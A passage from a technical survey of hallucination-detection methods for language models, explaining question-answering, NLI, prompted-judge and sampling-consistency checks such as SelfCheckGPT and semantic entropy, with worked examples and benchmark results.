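The differences add up to 1.4, so the distance is 0.7 and the question contributes a score of 0.3. Manakul and colleagues also tried a distance based only on whether the top options match, which would be 1 here. They tried Kullback–Leibler divergence too, which has no upper limit. Here it would be 1.46, giving a score of −0.46.

An unsupported claim can produce almost as large a distance as a contradicted one. For the Paris claim, the third model might assign a probability of 0.25 to each of four years when given the source. If it assigns 0.85 to 1891 and 0.05 to each of the others when given the output, the distance is 0.6. However, the model has to divide its probability among the four options even when the source contains no answer, so the unsupported claim passes if the model happens to assign a high probability to 1891.

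Some generated questions are poor, so MQAG drops those that the third model can't answer confidently even when given the output. It measures uncertainty by the effective number of options, which is 2 to the power of the entropy and ranges from 1 (all the probability on one option) to 4 (equal probability on all four). Manakul and colleagues reject questions that score above 2, which left about 30 to 36 of every 50 and improved the results. The question in the table scores 2.03, so the filter would narrowly reject it even though it exposes a real error.

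They compared the methods by their correlation with human scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The table shows results for the three datasets where they correlated scores for individual summaries with human judgements of faithfulness. The first consists of CNN and Daily Mail summaries. The other two come from XSum, a collection of one-sentence news summaries that rephrase their source articles more.

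| Method | CNN/Daily Mail | XSum, 239 summaries | XSum, 2,500 summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.34 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| NLI on the whole source | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| QAGS | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| MQAG (better version) | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.32 |

BERTScore was the best method on the first dataset and useless on the second, probably because similarity is a better guide when summaries stay close to the source's wording. MQAG was more reliable but slow, taking about three seconds per question on an old GPU, or two and a half minutes for 50 questions.

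### Prompting a language model

A language model can also do the whole comparison when prompted. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and a summary and asked for any information "not supported by the article". Each model returned either a reason and the exact unsupported words, or "none". Any answer other than "none" counted as detecting a hallucination.

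GPT-5 Mini agreed with the existing human labels on 88.7% of 1,600 summaries in one dataset and 86.0% of 235 in another. Gemini agreed on 86.9% and 87.7%, respectively. In the larger dataset, 81.6% of the summaries are consistent, so GPT-5 Mini did only 7.1 percentage points better than a checker that accepted every summary, and Gemini only 5.3.

A language model may also use knowledge that the source doesn't contain. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) describe a model that accepted a statement about football because it treated "Red Devils" and "United" as the same club. Manchester United is nicknamed the Red Devils, but a reader who didn't know this could reasonably have called the statement unsupported. In the Curie example, a model that knows the correct year might reject an output that faithfully copies the misprint.

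The prompt also affects how well a language model makes this comparison. When Seo and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, 11 of the 12 models they tested performed better. They suspect that a general instruction can't cover all the borderline cases.

### Choosing what to check

A checker can apply most of these methods to the whole output, to each sentence or to each claim. Smaller units show where an error is and make it easier to notice when the source supports only part of the output. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that the paper's system sometimes failed to split a multi-part claim and accepted it when the evidence supported only part of it. Smaller units are not always better, though, and *CREDENCE* cites one study in which finer splitting improved NLI checks and another in which the best size depended on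 the checker.

A claim also has to make sense on its own. Nobody can check "This is not considered overpopulation" without knowing what "this" refers to. Seo and colleagues used a language model to screen claims from 14 datasets for this sort of problem and discarded about 42% of the examples. A program can replace pronouns with names or, as *DecMetrics* (2025) describes, have a language model write the missing context into the claim. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) tests another approach, which leaves the small claims unchanged but checks each one a second time alongside the full original statement.

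Adding context makes claims longer, which brings back the problem that splitting was meant to solve. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a short text saying that France is in Europe and has a 2026 population of 64.5 million, not counting the overseas departments. If only the year is wrong, a single claim containing all these details mixes correct and incorrect information.

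- VeriScore, which keeps details attached to their claim, extracts two claims. The second fails because of the year, so the score is 50%.
- RefChecker breaks the text into four short facts and only the one with the year fails, so the score is 75%. But another of the four is just "France has a population of 64.5 million". A source that includes the overseas departments could contradict it, which would lower the score to 50%.
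- TriQua checks the population claim with its details attached but counts the details separately. Three of its four units pass, so the score is 75%.

TriQua removes duplicates because repetition also changes the score. For example, it may extract the club twice, once with each trophy, from a sentence about the two trophies that Ronaldo won while playing for Corinthians. If the source supports the trophies but not the club, the score is 50% with the repeat and 67% without it.

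On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.082, compared with 0.085 for RefChecker and 0.090 for VeriScore. All three methods used the same language model. TriQua's advantage is small, and the comparison may favour methods that split text into smaller claims, because the human score is the share of very short facts that are supported.

### The strict rule and averaging

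If s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the units, there are two common ways to score the whole output:

strict score = min(s₁, …, sₙ)

average score = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

Faithfulness requires support for every claim, so the strict rule scores an output 0 if any claim is unsupported. In an example from Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.67 under averaging. Their paper, *Averaging Bias*, also finds that human labels often fit the average better than the strict score.

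In *HalluScan* (2026), a language model splits the response into claims, and the score is the share that it finds supported. This average is a reasonable measure of how much of a text is reliable, but it can hide a serious error among many correct details. In one case from *TRUE*, the source text described police questioning a French politician and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The output changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". The question-answering score was still high because most of the generated questions had the same answer in both texts.

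The strict rule catches such cases, but it also means that one mistaken rejection by the checker fails the whole output. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, and its mistakes are independent. A faithful three-sentence output then passes 86% of the time, but a faithful 20-sentence output passes only 36% of the time.

Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, found both effects in a system that combines three models and confirms a claim only if its parts hold. On multi-sentence news summaries, the system caught 33 of 57 unsupported summaries, while one of the three models reading each summary as a whole caught 21. Much of the gain came from checking one sentence at a time. But on a dataset built from Wikipedia citations, the system accepted only 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the same model alone. Hobbs and Hinson founded the company that sells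 the system.

### Results on pooled datasets

*TRUE* brought together 11 datasets of summaries, dialogue, fact verification and paraphrases. It labelled each text as either consistent or inconsistent with its source, regardless of whether the text was true. The averages below cover nine of the datasets, because the sentence-pair method was trained on data from the other two.

| Method | Average AUROC |
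|---|---|
| Word overlap | 0.638 |
| BERTScore | 0.714 |
| Question answering (Q², which compares answers by NLI) | 0.807 |
| NLI on sentence pairs | 0.814 |
| NLI on the whole source | 0.815 |
| Average of the last three methods | 0.860 |

In *TRUE*, the NLI and question-answering methods performed similarly, and averaging their scores improved results because the methods often failed on different examples. *TRUE* did not test prompted language models.

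Researchers now often use LLM-AggreFact, another collection of 11 datasets. Each item contains a source, a claim and a label for whether the source supports the claim, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The main metric is mean balanced accuracy over the 11 datasets. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.6% for Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose open model. In November 2026, the best published score was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max. It is a decision model, a new type of model that chooses from a fixed list of answers and returns probabilities instead of writing text.

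Hobbs and Hinson's three-model system also scored 79.5% on all 29,320 test claims, with a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. The gap between the 2025 and 2026 figures is therefore about as wide as the uncertainty in one of them. On a sample of 2,992 claims, the system scored 80.0%, not significantly different from the 79.6% scored by a general-purpose frontier model given a single instruction. These scores are averages, and results varied widely between datasets. The system scored 91% on steps of reasoning but only 60% on answers to experts' questions, where the leading models did no better.

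Some of the remaining errors may be in the labels. Seo and colleagues took 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact, and judged 6.7% mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. After they corrected the mislabelled examples and removed the ambiguous ones, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth of nine models, and OpenAI's o1 rose from third to second. However, their procedure probably favours language models, because they checked a label only if at least one of four language models had disagreed with it. Mistakes that all four shared with the original annotators stayed in the data.

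Two checkers with nearly the same balanced accuracy can differ widely in how often they accept unsupported claims. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compares the decision model Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Jev's balanced accuracy was 73.3% and Astra's was 73.8%, but Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, while Astra accepted 14.1%. Jev cost about 5 cents per thousand claims, and Astra cost $8.93.

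*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger contrast on 2,675 responses that models wrote from supplied documents.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinated responses missed | Sound responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider (decision model) | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% |
| Jev (decision model) | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol (language model) | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% |

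At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 responses contained a hallucination, Decider would miss about 32 of them and wrongly flag 29 of the other 900. GPT-6 Sol would miss six and wrongly flag 259.

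## SelfCheckGPT and how it compares an output with the model's own samples

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues presented in December 2023 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, checks a model's output against other answers from the same model. It can be used when the user has no source at hand, such as when they ask a model for a short biography of Marie Curie. It needs no database, and it works on models that return only text.

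The method assumes that a model tends to repeat what it has learned and to vary what it makes up. Manakul and colleagues illustrate this with unfinished sentences. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model trained on a lot of text about Messi gives most of the probability to words like "footballer". After "John Smith is a", many words are plausible, so repeated sampling produces different professions. In another example, the model describes Giuseppe Mariani as a footballer in one answer, a violinist in another and a painter in a third, which suggests that the answers are made up. But a model can also give the same false answer every time, and comparing samples then doesn't reveal the error.

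### The procedure

SelfCheckGPT scores a response in four steps:

1. Ask the model for the main response, which is the one to check, at temperature 0.
2. Send the same prompt N more times at temperature 1 to get the samples. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
3. Split the main response into sentences. Compare each sentence with every sample and combine the results into one score, normally from 0 (consistent with the samples) to 1 (inconsistent).
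4. Average the sentence scores to get a score for the passage.

If S(i) is the score of the i-th sentence and the response has I sentences:

passage score = (S(1) + S(2) + … + S(I)) / I

SelfCheckGPT's passage score is the average of its sentence scores, so three sentences that score 0.05, 0.10 and 0.90 give a passage score of 0.35. As with averages over a source document, this can hide one bad sentence among good ones. When Li and colleagues added SelfCheckGPT to their test bed, they used the highest sentence score instead, which would be 0.90 in this example. Results reported for "SelfCheckGPT" in two papers can therefore come from different scoring rules.

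SelfCheckGPT scores only the sentences in the main response, using the samples as evidence. If all 20 samples mention Curie's 1911 prize in chemistry and the main response leaves it out, the score does not change.

### Five ways to score a sentence

Step 3 leaves open how to compare a sentence with a sample. Manakul and colleagues tried five ways.

**BERTScore.** For each sample, a program finds the sentence most similar to the one under test. It then averages these similarities over the samples and subtracts the result from 1:

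S_BERT(i) = 1 − (1/N) Σₙ maxₖ B(rᵢ, sₖⁿ)

Here rᵢ is the i-th sentence of the main response, sₖⁿ is the k-th sentence of the n-th sample, and B is their BERTScore. If the best matches in four samples have BERTScores of 0.95, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.90, the sentence's score is 0.07. A wrong year may barely change the score, just as when an output is compared with a source.

**Question answering.** This variant uses the multiple-choice questions of MQAG, with the samples in place of the source. If the sample's answer matches the main response's answer in a samples and differs in d samples, the score for question q is:

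S_QA(i, q) = d / (a + d)

The sentence score is the average over its questions. Manakul and colleagues also derive a second formula from Bayes' rule. Assume that a sentence is equally likely to be true or false before anyone looks at the samples. Let β₁ be the chance that a false sentence produces a mismatch with a given sample, and β₂ the chance that a true one produces a match. If the samples are independent, the probability that the sentence is false is:

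S_QA(i, q) = γ₂ᵈ / (γ₁ᵃ + γ₂ᵈ), where γ₁ = β₂ / (1 − β₁) and γ₂ = β₁ / (1 − β₂)

If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.8, then γ₁ and γ₂ are both 4. With three matches and one mismatch, this formula gives a probability of falsehood of 4 / (64 + 4), or about 0.06, whereas simple counting gives 0.25. The counts do not have to be whole numbers, so a sample can count for less when it hardly helps to answer the question. The formula's weakness is its independence assumption. With fifteen matches and five mismatches, it puts the probability of falsehood below one in a million, which is far too confident if the samples share a mistake.

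**N-gram.** An n-gram model predicts each token from the few before it. The simplest version, a unigram model, ignores context and gives each token a probability equal to its share of the training text. Manakul and colleagues train a new n-gram model on the samples together with the main response, so that every token under test has appeared at least once. The score is the negative log probability of the sentence's least likely token:

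S_n-gram(i) = maxⱼ (−log p̃ᵢⱼ)

Here p̃ᵢⱼ is the n-gram model's probability for the j-th token of the i-th sentence. A second version averages over the tokens instead of taking the maximum. Suppose the samples and the main response contain 4,000 tokens in total, including "1903" 40 times and "1908" once. With natural logs, the correct year, "1903", scores 4.6 and the false one, "1908", scores 8.3. A correct word that appeared only once would also score 8.3.

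This score has no upper limit, unlike the other four. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) converts it to a scale from 0 to 1 and reverses it, so a high score there means the response is consistent.

**NLI.** An NLI model takes a sample as the premise and the sentence as the hypothesis. It produces a raw score, or logit, for entailment (zₑ), contradiction (z_c) and neutral. SelfCheckGPT ignores the neutral logit and turns the other two into a probability:

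P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ) = exp(z_c) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z_c))

S_NLI(i) = (1/N) Σₙ P(contradict | rᵢ, Sⁿ)

With logits of 2 for entailment and 0 for contradiction, the probability is 1 / (7.389 + 1), or 0.119.

**Prompt.** A language model receives a sample and the sentence, with the question "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" It has to answer yes or no. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1, and anything else, labelled N/A, as 0.5. If xᵢⁿ is the value for the i-th sentence and the n-th sample:

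S_Prompt(i) = (1/N) Σₙ xᵢⁿ

Verdicts of Yes, Yes, No and N/A average (0 + 0 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.375. The N/A value seldom matters, because GPT-3 answered yes or no about 98% of the time.

### Contradiction and lack of support

The NLI and prompt variants are the two strongest, and they measure different relations, though people often treat them as versions of the same test that differ in cost. The prompt variant tests whether a sample supports a fact, so a sample that omits the fact counts against it. The NLI variant scores contradiction, and omitting a fact does not contradict it. The NLI variant also drops the neutral class, which affects how it scores omissions.

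*A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents the two-class formula beside the usual three-class one. With the same logits of 2 for entailment and 0 for contradiction, and a neutral logit of 5, the three-class probabilities are 4.7% for entailment, 94.6% for neutral and 0.6% for contradiction. The NLI model's output therefore strongly indicates that the sample neither supports nor contradicts the sentence, but the two-class score is still 0.119. Swapping the entailment and contradiction logits leaves neutral at 94.6% but raises the score to 0.881. When a sample omits a fact, its score thus depends on the relative probabilities of entailment and contradiction, even though both are unlikely.

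Suppose all 20 samples about Curie date her physics prize to 1903. Six also date her move to Paris to 1891, and the other 14 do not mention the move. For those 14, assume the NLI probabilities from the earlier Paris example: 0.04 for entailment, 0.85 for neutral and 0.11 for contradiction. Without the neutral class, the probability of contradiction becomes 0.11 / 0.15, or 0.73. Whenever a sample gives the relevant date, assume the NLI model assigns a probability of 1 to one class.

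| Sentence in the main response | Prompt | NLI, two classes (SelfCheckGPT) | NLI, three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curie shared the physics prize in 1903 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1891 (true) | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.08 |
| Curie moved to Paris in 1895 (false) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.38 |

All three methods rank the false date above the true one. But the prompt variant gives the true date a score of 0.70 only because most samples leave it out, and a threshold of 0.5 would flag it. The three-class version avoids that false alarm but misses the false date at the same threshold. The two-class scores could easily have been different. If the NLI model's probabilities for the 14 samples had slightly favoured entailment, at 0.11 against 0.04 for contradiction, the two Paris scores would have been 0.19 and 0.49.

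It isn't obvious whether contradiction or missing support is the better sign of an error. A model may invent a detail only once, in which case no sample contradicts it and missing support is the only clue. But true details that a model mentions only occasionally may also lack support in the samples. The prompt variant, which checks for support, should therefore work best when most one-off details are false.

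Long sentences make the problem worse. Suppose a true sentence contains five details, and each appears independently in 80% of the samples. Only 33% of the samples contain all five, so a strict judge would score the sentence 0.67. Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that checking whole sentences is a limitation of their work. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) instead compares individual facts across the samples, either as plain text or as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things.

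Later researchers have disagreed about what to do with neutral results. *LUQ* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a method for scoring uncertainty in long answers, uses entailment instead of contradiction because a response that contradicts nothing may be irrelevant. The reasoning is sound, but like SelfCheckGPT, LUQ drops the neutral class. The two remaining probabilities add up to 1, so for any one sentence and sample, LUQ's entailment score is 1 minus SelfCheckGPT's contradiction score, and an irrelevant sample affects both in the same way. The methods differ more in what they average, since LUQ scores every response, not just the main one, against all the others.

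Li and colleagues restore the neutral class and compute the contradiction probability over all three classes. This can change the scores of many sentences. Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, found that neutral was the most likely class for 40% to 70% of the sentences in long answers. In their example, the prompt is "Tell me about Einstein", and one sample may describe his academic work, another his early career and a third his personal life.

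Putting the neutral class back does not always help, however. Luo and colleagues tested versions of their method on text from GPT-4.1-mini. Adding the neutral probability to the uncertainty score, with a weight of 0.5, raised the correlation with factuality from 0.51 to 0.56 on biographies but lowered it from 0.29 to 0.20 on LongFact, a set of prompts covering 38 topics. They suggest that a neutral verdict sometimes means the model is unsure and sometimes only that the sample is about something else, so no fixed weight works for both cases.

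### Results on GPT-3 biographies

In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tested the variants on passages GPT-3 wrote about 238 people from WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. They chose people with long articles to avoid very obscure subjects, but human annotators still found inaccuracies in 73% of the 1,908 sentences.

The table gives AUC-PR for finding non-factual and factual sentences. The last column is the Pearson correlation, times 100, between the passage scores and the average human labels.

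| Method | Non-factual sentences | Factual sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| GPT-3's least likely token in each sentence | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| Unigram | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

The second row shows the best grey-box baseline for finding non-factual sentences. Manakul and colleagues conclude that their approach beats grey-box methods by a considerable margin, but on non-factual sentences only the NLI and prompt variants did. The other three did worse than GPT-3's own token probabilities. Drawing 20 samples is therefore not enough to beat the baseline, and how a detector compares them matters at least as much.

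SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant scores about three-quarters of the way from guessing to perfect at detecting non-factual sentences, and a little over halfway at detecting factual ones. The score for factual sentences matters more to a reader who wants to know which sentences to trust.

In a harder test, Manakul and colleagues removed the 32 passages in which every sentence was a major inaccuracy and looked for major inaccuracies in the remaining 1,632 sentences. Guessing scores 29.72 on this task. The prompt variant scored 53.19, only a third of the way from guessing to perfect, and NLI scored 45.17. Both still beat the best token-probability baseline, which scored 38.89. The high error rate had helped in the original test, where much of the success seems to have come from recognising passages that were wrong throughout, which is easier than finding an isolated error in a mostly sound text.

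The passage correlation of 78.32 means the prompt scores account for about 61% of the variation in the human scores, which is enough to sort passages roughly by reliability.

The prompt variant may have had an unfair advantage because its judge, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), was a different model from the one that wrote the passages. ChatGPT could have used any knowledge it had of these people to reject a false sentence even when the sample supported it. But this is unlikely to explain most of the result, because a small NLI model with far less world knowledge scored only about a point lower on both sentence tasks.

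### Probabilities from a substitute model

When a commercial model does not return token probabilities, a user could feed its output to an open model and use that model's probabilities instead. Manakul and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-30B and other open models, but it worked badly.

LLaMA's average token probability scored 75.43 at finding non-factual sentences, hardly better than guessing. The same measure computed from GPT-3's own probabilities scored 83.21. The least likely token's probability, GPT-3's best measure, scored only 74.01 with LLaMA. Its passage correlation was −22.83, so the passages it rated less factual tended to be more accurate. LLaMA's average entropy, which measures how widely it spread probability over the possible tokens at each step, did better, at 80.80. Its passage correlation was 33.80, less than half that of the prompt variant.

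This is probably partly because a substitute model may give a true sentence a low probability when it would have worded the sentence differently or never learned the fact. Neither is much evidence of whether GPT-3 was guessing. Samples from GPT-3 avoid this problem because they come from the same model that wrote the sentence being checked.

### The number of samples and the cost

In the 2023 tests, performance improved with more samples, but the gains had become small by 20 samples. The n-gram variant needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, probably because it estimates the frequency of every token from the samples alone.

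Sampling error explains the diminishing returns. Suppose a model's samples support a certain sentence half the time, so the prompt score should be 0.5. With five independent samples, the score will typically be off by about 0.22. With 20, the typical error falls to 0.11, and halving it again would take 80. More samples give a better estimate of how often the model repeats itself, but they don't make repetition a better indicator of truth.

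Five samples may be enough for some tasks. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) used SelfCheckGPT to check answers by Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to questions from the WebQA dataset.

| Variant | Samples | AUC-PR | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 5 | 0.54 | 8.4 seconds |
| Prompt | 20 | 0.54 | 14.1 seconds |
| Question answering | 5 | 0.51 | 29.2 seconds |
| Question answering | 20 | 0.50 | 61.6 seconds |

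The extra 15 samples took more time and gained nothing. This is one small model on one dataset.

Manakul and colleagues also acknowledge that the prompt variant, their best, requires a lot of computation. The biographies have about eight sentences each, so checking one against 20 samples takes about 160 separate judgements from a language model, in addition to generating the samples. The whole test set requires 38,160 judgements. The NLI variant makes the same number of comparisons with a small model that a user can run locally. It scored only 0.92 points lower on non-factual sentences and 1.01 lower on factual ones, so it is the better choice for most purposes, and later studies have mostly used it.

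### Newer models and other topics

Manakul and colleagues also acknowledge as a limitation that they tested only biographies, and they suggest extending the work to places and objects. Later studies have done something similar with the NLI variant and newer models, and have mostly found lower correlations.

Zhang et al. and Luo et al., whose results appear in the table below, use FActScore instead of human labels. FActScore automatically measures the share of a text's claims that a knowledge source supports. Both report negative correlations because they compare uncertainty with factuality. The table omits the minus signs, so a higher number is always better.

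| Study | Model that wrote the text | Task | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manakul and colleagues | GPT-3 | Biographies | 0.74 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Biographies | 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Biographies | 0.65 |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-4 | Biographies | 0.53 |
| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | Biographies | 0.49 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama3-70B | Biographies | 0.29 |
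| Luo and colleagues | GPT-4.1-mini | LongFact | 0.18 |
| Luo and colleagues | Llama3-70B | LongFact | 0.04 |

Better models may be part of the explanation. GPT-4 had the highest factuality score of the six models Zhang and colleagues tested, at 80.8%, and it declined to answer about 13% of the questions. Most of its remaining answers were accurate and had low uncertainty scores, and a correlation tends to be weaker when scores vary little. Gemini 1.0 Pro, which had the highest correlation, scored only 43.2% for factuality.

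Luo and colleagues also drew five responses at a temperature of 0.7, while the GPT-3 test used 20 samples at temperature 1. Having fewer and less varied samples makes a consistency score less informative. Even so, each model in their tests had a lower correlation on LongFact than on biographies under the same settings. SelfCheckGPT's reputation rests on biographies, which were probably an easy case. Most biographies cover the same few facts, such as dates, places and occupations, so the samples overlap and can be compared.

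Short answers have even more overlap, because every sample addresses the same question. Wang and Zhang tested 11 sampling methods on four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and three question-answering datasets, with five samples per question. The NLI variant of SelfCheckGPT had the highest average AUROC, 78.28, but the next two methods scored 78.18 and 78.08. With 500 questions for each model and dataset, such a small lead is weak evidence that it is the better method. Its results ranged from 72.22 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 84.41 for Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, both on the same set of trivia questions.

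## Other black-box methods that use repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT compares each sentence of an output with other answers to the same prompt. Several other methods also check for disagreement between answers, but they compare units other than sentences, reword the question or use a different model to answer it. The alternative that needs the least compute is to ask the model how confident it is.

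| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | A question and about ten sampled answers | One score for the question |
| Self-contradiction test | A text and a second sentence on each point in it | A yes-or-no verdict on each pair of sentences |
| Rewording | Several versions of a question, with an answer to each | One score for the question |
| Second model | Answers to the same question from two models | A score for how far the models disagree |
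| FactSelfCheck | A text and samples from the same prompt | A score for each fact in the text |
| Stated confidence | A question | An answer with a number attached |

### Semantic entropy

The entropy measure of Liang and colleagues works only if a program can tell which answers match. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings, so a program that counts strings would score a model as inconsistent even if it always named the same city. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, solved this by grouping the answers by meaning first. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested the method more widely. It has three steps:

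1. Sample several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Take the answers one at a time and compare each with the first member of every existing group. If the two entail each other in the context of the question, the answer joins that group. If it matches no group, it starts a new one.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

The main version weights each group by the probabilities of its answers, which makes it a grey-box method. Farquhar and colleagues also give a black-box version that needs only counts. If group c contains n(c) of the M answers:

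p(c) = n(c) / M

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose seven of ten answers date Curie's physics prize to 1903, two to 1911 and one to 1908. Then:

SE = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

The score would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. It also depends on the base of the logarithm. *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy* (2025) uses base 10, which gives the groups in this example a score of 0.35. That study discarded questions that scored above a cut-off of 0.3 or 0.6. Applying the same cut-offs to scores calculated with the natural logarithm would discard far too many questions.

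Semantic entropy gives each question a single score, so users who received "1903" and "1908" would both see 0.80. SelfCheckGPT would score "1908" much higher than "1903", because most samples contradict "1908". *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between uncertainty, which describes the spread of possible answers to a prompt, and confidence, which describes a single answer.

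The method requires ten answers plus the entailment checks. Sorting the Curie answers takes 11 comparisons if they arrive in order of group, while ten answers that all differ would take 45. Each comparison checks entailment in both directions. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses a Bayesian estimate to reach the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average.

Two-way entailment can be too strict. When Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The year doesn't entail the full date, so the method put these answers in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer. The method also can't detect a false answer that the model repeats every time. Farquhar and colleagues aim to detect only what they call confabulations, which are false answers that change with irrelevant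 details such as the random seed.

Long answers need another step, because one sample may cover a person's family and the next their career. Farquhar and colleagues split the text into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. They sample three new answers to each question and group them with the original claim. On 150 claims from GPT-4 biographies, this method worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

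On shorter answers, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning. The models were versions of LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral, which are all now old. Semantic entropy has done much worse in recent comparisons.

### Self-contradiction tests

Samples of a long text often don't mention the fact that a user wants to check. Mündler, He and colleagues (2023), in *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, avoid this by making the model write a second sentence on the same point. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on August 15, 1955. The test then runs as follows:

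1. A small program reduces the sentence to a subject, a relation and an object, and removes the object. This leaves "He; was born; _".
2. The model sees the preceding text and this gap, and writes a new sentence to fill it. ChatGPT wrote "He was born in 1960."
3. A second model, the analyser, explains whether the sentences contradict each other and then answers yes or no. The same model can play both parts.

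Checking an eight-sentence biography with one gap per sentence takes eight new sentences and 16 calls to the analyser. For the same biography, SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant needs 20 full samples and about 160 judgements.

One pair of sentences can be enough to reveal an error, because two contradictory sentences can't both be true. This is a stronger argument than any based on how often an answer recurs, but it doesn't show which sentence is false. Suppose a model gives the right year 70% of the time. If the text contains the right year, the second sentence will still contradict it 30% of the time. If the model instead gives the same wrong year 70% of the time and the text contains that year, a single test will usually miss the error.

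Mündler and colleagues found contradictions in 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. In 63.1% of the contradictions, both sentences were false. The researchers could not verify 35.2% of the contradictions using Wikipedia or web searches, so the test can find errors that a search would miss. With ChatGPT as the analyser, detection reached an F1 of about 80%, but this measures how well the method finds contradictions, not false sentences. *Hallucination Detection and Hallucination Mitigation* (2024) notes that Vicuna-13B, a small open model, did notably worse as the analyser.

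### Rewording the question and asking a second model

Repeated sampling changes only the random draws, so if a question's wording misleads the model, every sample may contain the same mistake. Ermilova and colleagues describe input clarification ensembling, which generates K rewordings of the input and uses the answers to estimate uncertainty. This requires K answers, plus the calls that write the rewordings and compare the answers. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) does something similar with reasoning problems, giving each sample a different prompt template to elicit a different strategy. One of the scores it tests is the entropy of the final answers.

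Comparing answers to reworded questions fails if the rewording changes what is being asked. If one version asks when Curie won her physics prize and another asks when she won a Nobel Prize, a model could correctly answer 1903 to the first and 1911 to the second.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes cross-model disagreement, a method that compares answers within and between models. Suppose one model answers "1908" ten times and another answers "1903" ten times. Semantic entropy is 0 for each model because its ten answers are the same, but comparing the two models shows that their answers differ.

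This takes 20 answers instead of 10 and requires access to another model. The score also doesn't show which model is wrong. A weaker second model would raise false alarms about correct answers, and two models that had learned the same mistake would agree.

### FactSelfCheck

SelfCheckGPT gives a sentence one score even if the sentence contains several facts. *FactSelfCheck* uses a language model to break a text into triples, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and scores each one. It first lists the people, things and relations in the text, then extracts the triples from each sentence.

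In the text variant, a language model decides whether each sample supports each triple. In the frequency variant, the model also extracts triples from the samples, reusing the names and relations from the original text so that matching facts have the same form. A program then counts exact matches over N samples:

score(f) = 1 − (number of samples containing f) / N

If six of 20 samples mention that Curie moved to Paris in 1891, this fact scores 0.70, the same as under SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant. Omissions still count against a true fact even when the units being checked are smaller.

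The variants differ greatly in how many model calls they need. The GPT-3 biographies have about eight sentences and 23 extracted facts each. With 20 samples, the text variant needs about 470 calls per biography, almost three times as many as SelfCheckGPT. The frequency variant needs about 30, because it matches triples without further calls. Both variants also need calls to generate the samples.

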